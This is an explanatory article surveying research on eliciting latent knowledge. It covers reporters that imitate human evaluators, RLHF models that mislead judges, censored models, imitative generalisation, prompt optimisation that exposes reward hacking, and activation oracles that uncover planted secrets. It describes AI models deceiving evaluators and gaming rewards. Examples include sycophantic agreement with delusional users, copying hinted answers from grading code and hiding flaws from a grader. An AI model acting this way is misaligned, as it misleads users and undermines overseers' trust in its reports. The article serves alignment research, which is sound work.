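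Christiano and colleagues tested each training method by looking for any conceivable case in which it might produce the wrong reporter. They rejected a method if they found a single plausible case, because they wanted a method that would keep working however capable models became. A case counted only if it involved a plainly wrong answer to a question the model understood and had the information to answer correctly.

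The first strategy was to look for training data on which the human simulator would fail. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, gets it right, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

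AI assistants might teach people the relevant physics. But even if debate or amplification produced perfectly trustworthy assistants, they might need too much training. A network that predicts how proteins fold may need far less training than one that can also explain the folding to people. The predictor could therefore use facts that the assistants had not yet discovered, and a reporter could pass every test by simulating people together with their assistants.

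Another possibility was imitative generalisation, which searches for the changes to people's understanding that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the most accurate understanding might not include familiar objects such as diamonds, so people who adopted it could not label anything about them.

Better data was therefore not enough in the worst case. Training would also have to favor the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make it do so and found cases where those failed too.

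They were nevertheless hopeful of significant progress within a year, and their organisation offered prizes for new ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Most proposals explored approaches its researchers had already considered. The organisation later returned to the diamond example in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which aimed to detect when the predictor expects the diamond to appear on camera for an unusual reason, such as tampering.

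### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for every relevant fact, decision and reward. Arrows show how the nodes affect one another, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the decision-maker has.

In one example, sunshine (Y) affects a weather station's measurements. An AI system sees the measurements and a question, gives an answer (D) and receives a reward (U). A variable is observable for a decision-maker if the diagram has an arrow from it to their decision, and latent otherwise. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so there is no arrow from Y to U and the reward cannot depend on Y directly.

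An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if D is the value that the system itself considers most likely:

D = argmax_y P_A(Y = y | what the system observes)

Here P_A is the probability under the system's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is untrue. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system whose observations are enough to determine the truth.

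The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best possible policy for every situation in a given range. A training strategy consists of a reward based on what developers can observe, a way of collecting data and an algorithm that produces the agent. The strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess, E, and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues prove two results:

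1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and predicts the evaluator's answers.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that predicts the evaluator.

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. An evaluator who nearly always falls for a certain camera trick makes learnable mistakes. One who presses the wrong button at random one time in ten does not, because the true answer is still the best prediction of what they will press.

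The proof of the second result compares the goal of giving the most likely true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator is always right during training, the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore counts as robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may select it. For example, a system might learn to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct. An honest system would then report a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, while a system that had learned to predict the engineer's judgment would approve the code.

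The theorem makes the argument about the two reporters precise. Its main contribution is to identify indifference between equally capable agents as the cause of the problem. The paper's title claims more than the theorem proves. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the dishonest agent, and it does not apply to strategies that have some way to choose between equally capable agents. Such strategies might include inspecting the network's internal workings or using a method that makes honesty simpler to learn, as Christiano's two-headed proposal was meant to do.

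Several assumptions make the problem easier than it is in reality. The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the developers do not have to find the diamond in an unfamiliar picture of the world. Every question names one variable unambiguously, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. Risks that remain under such favourable conditions deserve serious attention. Other assumptions limit the results. An honest agent states a single best guess rather than a set of probabilities, and the result about learnable mistakes requires the agent's answers to affect its reward only directly. A system whose answers lead people to change the world might not meet that condition.

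### Testing whether honesty carries over

The theorem does not establish which kind of model tends to result from training, so this has to be tested by experiment. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed using a model that had learned to predict both English and French text. Bilingual speakers would train it to answer questions about French grammar and word meanings, using answers that people who don't know French could check in reference books. They would then test it on questions about tone, such as whether an author sounds angry or sad, for which they had given it no correct answers.

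Christiano thought the test was more likely to succeed if people also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. Even without knowing the correct answer, they could reject one that merely translated a word, for instance. The model would then have to either tell the truth or bluff convincingly. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, while a commenter on the post thought a negative result was more than 80% likely.

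Even a success might have been misleading, because text from the internet already contains honest answers to questions about French but no answers to questions that nobody can answer. Christiano suggested that a model trained to play Go and explain its games might provide a better test. He also wanted experiments with only three to five kinds of question, because the real problem involves a few large jumps, from questions people can answer quickly to ones that need careful analysis, and then to ones they always get wrong.

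Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. Some skills carried over well. A 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on easy visual-pattern puzzles solved 75% of much harder ones. But reward models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed instructions, and instead preferred answers in the style of characters common in internet text. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often confused following instructions with behaviour that usually accompanied it. A model can therefore become better at hard problems without learning the standard its trainers meant to teach.

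### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models that could answer correctly but sometimes did not. They trained the models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". For addition, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

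The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice's name. For these questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either, the same ambiguity as with the two reporters. They tested the probes on hard questions with Bob's name, where the two answers often differ.

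They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieved was

(probe's score − lower score) / (upper score − lower score)

The lower score, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, averaged 0.53, and the upper score, from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice's name, averaged 0.87. The best kind of probe achieved an average of 75% of the improvement between them, equivalent to a score of about 0.79. This percentage varied widely between subjects. It ranged from 40% to 92% on nine sets of questions, and on the other two the upper and lower scores were too close together for it to mean much. When the questions did not also become harder, the best result was 89%.

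Mallen and colleagues also tested an anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of false answers. Both results are encouraging because the probes usually tracked the truth and not the answer the model was about to give. But training encouraged these models to keep the truth readily available by rewarding them for stating it whenever Alice's name appeared, so latent knowledge may be harder to find in a model that never has to state it.

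### When approval rises without accuracy

Experiments with human judges show that training can easily favour answers that only look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train a model to answer questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and solve programming problems from the APPS dataset. They could check the answers to both tasks automatically. They recruited skilled evaluators from universities and a freelancing website to judge the model's answers from before and after RLHF.

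The researchers compared how often the answers were correct with how often the evaluators thought they were. They also measured how often evaluators approved a wrong answer. For this they used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that a change in the mix of right and wrong answers would not affect the comparison. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and evaluators became more likely to approve wrong ones.

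These evaluators made the kind of mistake that a model can learn to exploit. But the experiment does not show that the model had worked out the right answer and withheld it. It may only have learned a more persuasive style. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a model that gives false answers when it has demonstrably worked out the true ones.

### Facts that censored models still contain

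Chinese language models are an example. Their developers train them to avoid or deny certain facts about politically sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models still sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain at least some of these facts.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, began with 960 questions on 12 such subjects. They had one censored model, Qwen3-32B, answer each question five times and kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, 90 of them for the final test. To find out what a good answer should contain, they collected 20 answers to each question from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. They kept more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model.

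They then tried to get these facts out of Qwen3-32B and a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The smaller model's ordinary answers, ten per question, contained 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour, its answers contained 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must have learned the additional facts before the fine-tuning.

Two methods worked without further training. One was to place 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. The other was to drop the usual chat format and have the model continue a document that contrasted a censored AI with an unbiased one. Both also worked on three much larger censored models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had initially scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. No method eliminated false answers.

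The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues told a model that its answer came from another system and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

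It is less clear that the successful methods taught honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations also made answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on one standard collection of instructions and responses. These methods may only have weakened the censorship. The researchers also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that they always refused. Above all, people outside China have written about these facts at length, so the models had seen honest accounts of them. A model that discovers something no person knows will have no such account to draw on.

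Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, used the same 90 questions to test whether false training answers make a model dishonest more generally. They had Qwen 2.5 32B guess the writer's gender for each of 400 blog posts and explain its reasoning. It was wrong 29% of the time. They trained some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on its wrong answers. In another version, they kept the reasoning from correct answers but reversed the conclusion.

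Training on true answers and training on false answers had nearly the same effect on the censorship questions. With either kind, four of the trained versions repeated the Chinese government's account about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. Since a wrong guess might reflect ignorance, the researchers also selected 34 persuasive wrong answers and used a probe to check whether the model had inferred the author's gender. The probe identified the correct gender in 74% of these cases. Training on these 34 answers made the censorship answers slightly less honest but did not affect results on a separate test of lying under pressure.

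This was a small experiment on one kind of false answer, but it suggests that scattered false labels do not necessarily make a model deceptive in unrelated areas. The result is less reassuring when labellers make the same predictable mistake throughout training, because a model can then earn the highest reward by learning exactly when they will be wrong, without becoming dishonest about anything else.

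## Learning instructions that people can read and check

A network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, so people have to guess from its answers whether it is reporting the truth or predicting what they would say. Training could instead produce written instructions, which people could read and judge before relying on them.

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to do this when there is too much data for anyone to read. He imagined training a network on several years of forecasting questions with known outcomes, then asking it about the years to come. Many different networks would fit the old questions equally well but could give different forecasts for the new ones. Which network training produces depends on details such as which solution the algorithm finds most easily. Christiano wanted the choice to depend instead on people's prior, meaning how plausible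 they find an explanation before they see the data. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, named the idea imitative generalisation and explained it with photographs of dogs.

### Huskies on snow and huskies on grass

Suppose the labellers know dogs but can't name all the breeds. They have correctly labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and new, unlabelled photographs in which some huskies stand on grass. A network could fit the labelled photographs by learning that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It could also fit them by learning that any picture with a lot of white in the lower half shows a husky. People would find the second rule absurd, but nothing in the labelled photographs rules it out.

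Imitative generalisation searches for a text z, a set of labelling instructions, that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

People judge both probabilities. P(z) is how plausible they find the instructions before seeing any labelled photographs. P(y | x, z) is how likely they think label y is for photograph x, assuming the instructions are true. The sum runs over all the labelled photographs.

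People could not make these judgements for every candidate text and every photograph, so models learn to imitate them:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People read a candidate text, look at one photograph and judge how likely each label is. Another model learns to predict these judgements.
3. A computer uses the two models to search for the best z. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the models train again.
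4. People receive the best z and use it to label a random sample of the new photographs.
5. A final model trains on these labels and then labels the rest of the new photographs.

Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts or labels is more plausible, because few people could give a log-probability directly. InstructGPT's reward model also learned from human comparisons.

In an invented example that uses 200 labelled photographs and natural logarithms, the snow rule fits slightly better because white pixels are easier to recognise than a wolf-like dog.

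| Rule | Log prior | Probability given to each correct label | Sum over 200 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White ground means husky | −20 | 97% | −6.1 | −26.1 |
| Wolf-like dog means husky | −8 | 95% | −10.3 | −18.3 |

Selecting on fit alone would lead to the snow rule. When the human prior is included, the dog rule scores 7.8 higher. Labellers who have the dog rule correctly label a husky on grass.

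The prior has less influence as the data grows. The snow rule gains about 0.021 on the dog rule with each photograph, so it would overcome its disadvantage of 12 after about 576 photographs. If the two rules fitted equally well, the dog rule would stay ahead however many photographs there were. The method is therefore most reliable when the absurd explanation fits no better than the sensible one.

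The search gives the same result as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. If D is the whole labelled collection, the rule says

log P(z | D) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) − log P(D)

The last term is the same for every z, so the best-scoring text is the one people would find most probable if they could study the whole collection and update perfectly. In the example, they would consider the dog rule about 160,000 times as likely as the snow rule before updating, and about 2,500 times as likely after.

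Christiano wanted z to allow for several explanations rather than commit to one. For example, instructions for forecasting an epidemic might state that each infected person infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. The prior term then becomes a penalty for how far this distribution is from what people believed beforehand, measured by KL divergence.

### What the final model inherits from people

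Like the instrumental model, the final model predicts what a labeller would say, but this labeller has instructions based on the whole collection. The model also trains on a random sample of the photographs it will label, so there is no distribution shift. People generalise from snow to grass, guided by their standards for a sensible explanation.

The random sample protects only the model's average performance. One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, imagined a model that trains on N answers and then gives 10N more, where each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic. The model would have about a 90% chance of finishing training without a catastrophe, and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that such rare failures would need a separate remedy. He thought his proposal was still progress, because without it the overseers might not know enough to recognise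 a bad answer. He also expected the final model to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network.

Imitative generalisation scores z by how well it helps people predict the labels, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't help them scores badly. A simpler proposal is to train a model to make predictions and explain them, and to penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but that model could predict by one method and describe another.

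### Knowledge that does not fit in words

The instructions, Z, have to contain everything useful that a network could have learned from the data, or developers will prefer the network. This is difficult even for identifying dog breeds, because people learn breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, and the unconscious part of that skill may be hard to write down. Barnes suggests adding diagrams to the text, but it is much less clear what would help a person predict how a protein folds.

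Searching for a text is also harder than training a network, because words cannot change by tiny amounts. A training algorithm can calculate how a tiny change to each number in a network would affect the score, and then change all the numbers at once to improve it. Christiano suggested having people propose explanations, or small changes to existing ones, and training a model to imitate their proposals. The search could then run over that model's internal codes, where small changes are possible.

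Barnes proposes instead that z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, which might include, for example, that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. The search adjusts the network and the notes together, and can start from a network already trained on the labelled photographs. The notes can leave some parts unexplained, so they can be much shorter than a full description of the network. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. Written instructions would have to explain how to find edges from individual pixels, but a network that reports floppy ears and a fluffy coat would already have done most of the image processing.

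However, a note might be wrong in a way that the labelled photographs will not reveal, such as calling a snow detector a husky detector. People are supposed to catch this mistake when they judge the note's prior probability, since anyone who inspected the connections would see that the detector responded to snow and ignored ears, tail and fur. That requires them to understand the network well enough to notice.

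This version resembles Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge to help people do the task themselves. People would never use the network itself to do the task, so a hidden flaw in it could do less harm. Microscope AI extracts an explanation from a finished network, whereas imitative generalisation searches for an understandable one from the start. Both work only if the network's knowledge can be put in a form people understand. There is some evidence that this is possible for images. Barnes reports that the team behind OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of neurons in image-recognition networks, learned a lot about identifying dog breeds from using it.

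Christiano originally hoped that z could be as long as a library. A person would read it with the help of amplification or debate, in which AI systems would pick out the few passages that mattered for each question. Another model could generate the library a piece at a time, so that nobody had to store it. In later comments he moved away from this idea and expected z to be about the size of the network's own set of numbers and to look "quite a lot like" them. He also worried that his proposal might only restate the original problem.

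### Judging a text too long to read

For any one photograph, a person may need only the few sentences of z about similar dogs. The prior is harder to judge because it applies to the whole text. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, discussed this problem with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger in 2022. If the many statements in z were independent, small doubts about each would add up, as errors do in a large amplification tree. Real statements are not independent, so z could be far more plausible than this calculation implies, but working out how plausible requires knowing how the statements depend on one another.

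People usually handle this by considering a few related statements at a time, but Irving gave an example in which the statements do not fall into separate groups. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of tiny changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide the series.

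Irving also considered whether judgements about small groups of statements might be enough to work out the probability of the whole. They are not enough in general, as a roll of a four-sided die shows:

| Three statements about the roll | Each one true | Any two true | All three true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 50% | 25% | 0% |

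Someone who checked every statement and every pair of statements could not tell the two sets apart, even though the statements in the second set can never all be true. A dishonest AI debater could use this to make a contradictory z look plausible. People using the method would need some assurance that z contains no such patterns or that an opponent could easily point them out.

Another critic objected that people are bad at judging the prior probability of even fairly simple claims, which is why they need science. One answer is that science mostly works by collecting data, which enters through the other term of the objective. People can also use AI help to form their prior, or adopt the network's prior if they think it is better. This answer is reasonable because nobody has a better standard than human judgment to offer, but it does not make that judgment accurate. In the husky example, the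 snow rule would have won if people had set the dog rule's log prior 8 points lower.

### Training by rewriting a prompt

Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Language models have since made one part of it practical, because they can write and follow long instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) increased a model's reward by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message, without changing its weights. This is a form of "legible learning", in which a system stores what it learns as readable text.

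They used a method called GEPA with two language models. The executor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does the task. The optimiser (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5) reads the current prompt, ten of the executor's answers and their rewards, then writes a new prompt. If the new prompt earns a higher reward on the same ten tasks, GEPA tests it on 50 others and adds it to a pool. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one of the 50 tasks, so that it doesn't keep revising a single early success. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average reward.

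Biddulph and Carroll wanted to know whether a prompt would reveal reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. They built three environments with deliberate flaws:

- **Hinted MMLU** consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a piece of grading code, and the reward goes to whoever follows the hint. The other half reward the correct answer.
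- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about a delusional idea, such as whether new streetlights are spying on them. Notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a sensible answer.
- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, followed by a list of possible faults. The AI grader reads the list, so admitting a fault can cost the model its reward.

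In most runs, the researchers told the optimiser to look for strategies that exploit the reward, because the optimisers seemed to avoid suggesting any. The highest-scoring prompts described the exploits explicitly. "True reward" is the researchers' measure of what they actually wanted. Both it and the reward being optimised range from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Strategy in the best prompt | Reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
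|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (grading code) | Give the answer in the code, even if it is false | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Work out whether the user trusts AI, then agree or disagree | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | Call every link valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The researchers also trained the same executor by reinforcement learning and looked for the strategy in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Among models that hacked often, the prompts revealed the strategy more reliably than the chains of thought did. In Word Chain, prompts from runs with a request for exploits revealed it in 93% of the cases where the model hacked, compared with 1% for the chains of thought. Prompts from the only run that reached a similar hacking rate without such a request revealed it in 32%.

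This comparison favours prompts, because the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them first. The size of the gap also depends on which model is the judge. In Targeted Sycophancy, GPT-5 found the strategy in 45% of the chains of thought from the models that hacked most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%. The two judges disagreed on 18% of a sample of chains of thought but only 4% of prompts, which suggests that a written instruction is easier to interpret than a passing mention in a chain of thought.

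Important instructions can be hard to find in a long prompt, so the researchers also had a model try removing parts and check the effect on the reward. One Hinted MMLU prompt shrank from 742 characters to 208, while its reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. In every environment, the model could cut prompts by more than half while keeping at least 95% of the original reward, and the shortened prompts still revealed the exploit.

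### Deleting the unwanted instructions

People can delete a bad strategy once they can read it. Biddulph and Carroll used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human editor and told it which exploit to remove. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, it deleted the test for trusting users and the instructions to agree with them. It kept the advice to respond to everyone with empathy, explain that there is no evidence for their belief and recommend professional help. This editing lowered the hacking rate and raised the true reward in all three environments.

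They also tried a general instruction to remove anything that exploits a flaw in the scoring. In two environments this worked about as well, but in Word Chain it barely helped:

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited by a model that knew the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited by a model with only a general description | 0.41 | 43% |

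The editor given the general description left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". It had not seen the users' messages, which asked for criticism, so it had no basis for removing them. Anyone reviewing a prompt needs to know what task it will be used for, as well as what it says.

Traces of some exploits also survived editing. One edited prompt still described the executor as a logic engine built to interact with a grading script, which made the executor copy the script's answer more often. Another included an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the executor to support delusions with pseudoscience. The researchers think a careful human reader would probably notice such oddities, but they did not test this with human editors.

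A prompt can also understate or overstate how much the executor uses an exploit. Reading the prompt shows what the optimiser tried to teach, but people have to test the executor to find out what it does. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the executor rarely criticised itself whatever its prompt contained, so the optimiser did not need to write the exploit down. In some Hinted MMLU runs, the prompt instructed the executor to repeat an earlier wrong answer, but the user's message instructed it not to, and the executor did not reliably obey the prompt. When the researchers removed the user's instruction, the average reward for one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

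### What a prompt leaves in the weights

Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the executor as GEPA did, but it usually earned more reward. In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched it. To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll gave the optimiser answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. This raised the final reward in Word Chain by about 0.18 on average, but had no clear effect in the other two environments. Adding that model's chain of thought did not help.

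This method distills the teacher's habits into written instructions that people can read. A developer could use it to find out what reinforcement learning has taught a model. But if a model using the prompt gets less reward than the teacher, the teacher has learned something that the prompt leaves out, and that could be what matters for safety.

The experiment supports the hope behind imitative generalisation that a search over text can find strategies that are both effective and readable. But it is a much easier test than the husky problem. Each exploit fits in a sentence or two, and the rest of the knowledge stays in the executor's weights. For example, a Hinted MMLU prompt includes an instruction to answer unhinted questions correctly, but it doesn't explain any history or chemistry. In Christiano's proposal, z would have to supply whatever the labellers did not already know.

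GEPA also scores a prompt by how well a language model performs with it, so the prompt only has to work on the model. The traces that survived editing show that a prompt can work in ways a reader might not expect. In imitative generalisation, by contrast, people have to be able to use z themselves, or a model has to imitate people using it.

The two methods differ most in when people judge the text. Christiano's search weighs plausibility against fit from the start, while Biddulph and Carroll searched for reward alone and removed the bad parts afterwards. Removing bad rules does not supply the good ones that the search passed over. But a search that rewards plausibility may find text that exploits people's mistakes about what is plausible, much as a model exploits a flawed reward. Disguising an exploit earned no extra reward in GEPA's search, which may be one reason the exploits were so easy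 to read.

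## Training models to answer questions about themselves

Prompts produced by a search are readable, but most of what a model has learned stays in its weights. Some researchers therefore train one model to answer questions about another model's internal calculations, while others train a model to answer questions about its own behavior. Both methods need correct answers to train on, but nobody has them for most questions about what happens inside a model. Researchers instead train on cases where they know the answer, often because they planted a secret, a mistake or a bad habit in the model themselves. They hope the skill will carry over to cases where nobody knows the answer.

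### Activations as a second kind of input

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations hold what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it. A probe can test them for one property at a time. To ask open-ended questions instead, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, generated conversations in which a system prompt gave a model some trait, such as talking like a pirate. They then trained a second model to answer questions about the trait from the first model's activations. The second model did better than competing probes at tasks such as uncovering hidden system prompts.

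Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to turn this into a general tool. Their oracle is a copy of the target model, usually with a small set of extra trainable weights called a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. Near the start of the oracle's own processing, the software adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's activation h at each placeholder:

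h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 200), then ‖h‖ is 5 and the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The formula keeps the direction of v but scales it to the length of h, so activations from any layer are added at a size the oracle can handle. When the researchers replaced h with v instead of adding the two, activations at that layer grew about 100,000-fold during training.

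### A million questions with known answers

The training data contained about a million examples of three types:

| Type | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words came just before or after this? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The system prompt |

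The researchers took each of these answers from text or labels they already had, so nobody needs to understand the network to produce them. Context prediction needs no labelling, so developers can produce as much training data for it as they like.

Training on more types of example helped, and so did training on more examples. Karvonen and colleagues compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, one with all three types and one without context prediction. The first did better on most tests, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. Training took only about ten hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

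All the oracle's training activations came from the original target model, but the main tests used copies that the researchers had fine-tuned to contain new information.

### Recovering planted secrets

Three of the tests used secret-keeping models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). In the first, each of 20 models plays Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "moon" but never saying it, even when asked to spell it letter by letter. In the second, models tailor their answers to a user of one gender while denying that they know the user's gender. In the third, a model decodes and follows a hidden instruction without revealing it.

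To use the oracle, an auditor asks the secret-keeping model for its secret, collects its activations while it deflects, and then asks the oracle a question. The oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. However, making the model continue a sentence that began "The secret is" worked better than the oracle there, without using the model's internals.

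Another test used six models that the researchers had trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave each model a harmless request for a joke, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and passed the difference to the oracle. An AI investigator used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the training had been about. Its guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the mark for naming the topic. This matched the score of a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. Higher marks required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but only one of the six misbehaved much outside its topic.

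In the hardest test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for open models correctly answered questions about the person's favourite food, sport and so on about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. Their activations may therefore not have held the facts in an easily readable form.

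These results are encouraging because the answers were not in the text. But an oracle that finds a secret word 21% of the time is usually wrong, and a real auditor would have no list of secrets to check its answers against.

### Vague answers and nearby words

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on ordinary reasoning, where nobody had planted anything for the oracles to find. About half the answers were vague, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Specific answers were often made up. When the target was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle reported that the target was rearranging the letters of "BANANA". When the target was considering ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the target was thinking about eggs laid by hens.

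Correct answers were also hard to interpret because of "text inversion". Context prediction trains the oracle to recover words near an activation, so the oracle may reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. If so, the auditor could have read the text instead. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already found that a model given only the text could match or beat earlier methods on some standard tests.

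An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about facts that censored Chinese models tend to deny, the oracle did at least as well without inserted activations as with them.

They therefore designed tests in which neither the nearby text nor general knowledge would help. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer the target was about to give to an arithmetic problem. It repeatedly output 10 or 12, even when the answer was −8,369. In another, it had to detect when a user's stated preference had swayed the target's answer. Its AUROC was at most about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A simple probe reached 0.77, although that figure is probably too high because the researchers tested the probe on its training data.

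The most informative test used puzzles in two versions, one complete and one with essential information missing. The researchers took neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", from the target's reasoning on the complete version and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete one. They gave the oracle the activations for those words from each version. The oracle reported missing information 59% of the time for complete puzzles and 57% for incomplete ones, and gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. If the target's confusion affects those activations, this is strong evidence that the oracle fails to detect it. If not, the oracle had nothing to detect. Training a probe on the same activations could help show which is true.

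The oracles did show some signs of reading activations. When the researchers nudged a model's activations towards pirate talk, the oracle detected the change before any pirate talk appeared in the text. When choosing among four explanations for why a model had changed course, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words, but the test had just 15 questions.

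### Better oracles and better measurements

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Their most useful change was to the training questions. Another model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also used text the target had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

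They also created AObench, a set of tests on which random guessing scores zero. The changes raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers became less vague, and doubling the insertion strength raised the score for not making things up from 79% to 85%. But Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in ability as marginal, and the new oracles still often make things up.

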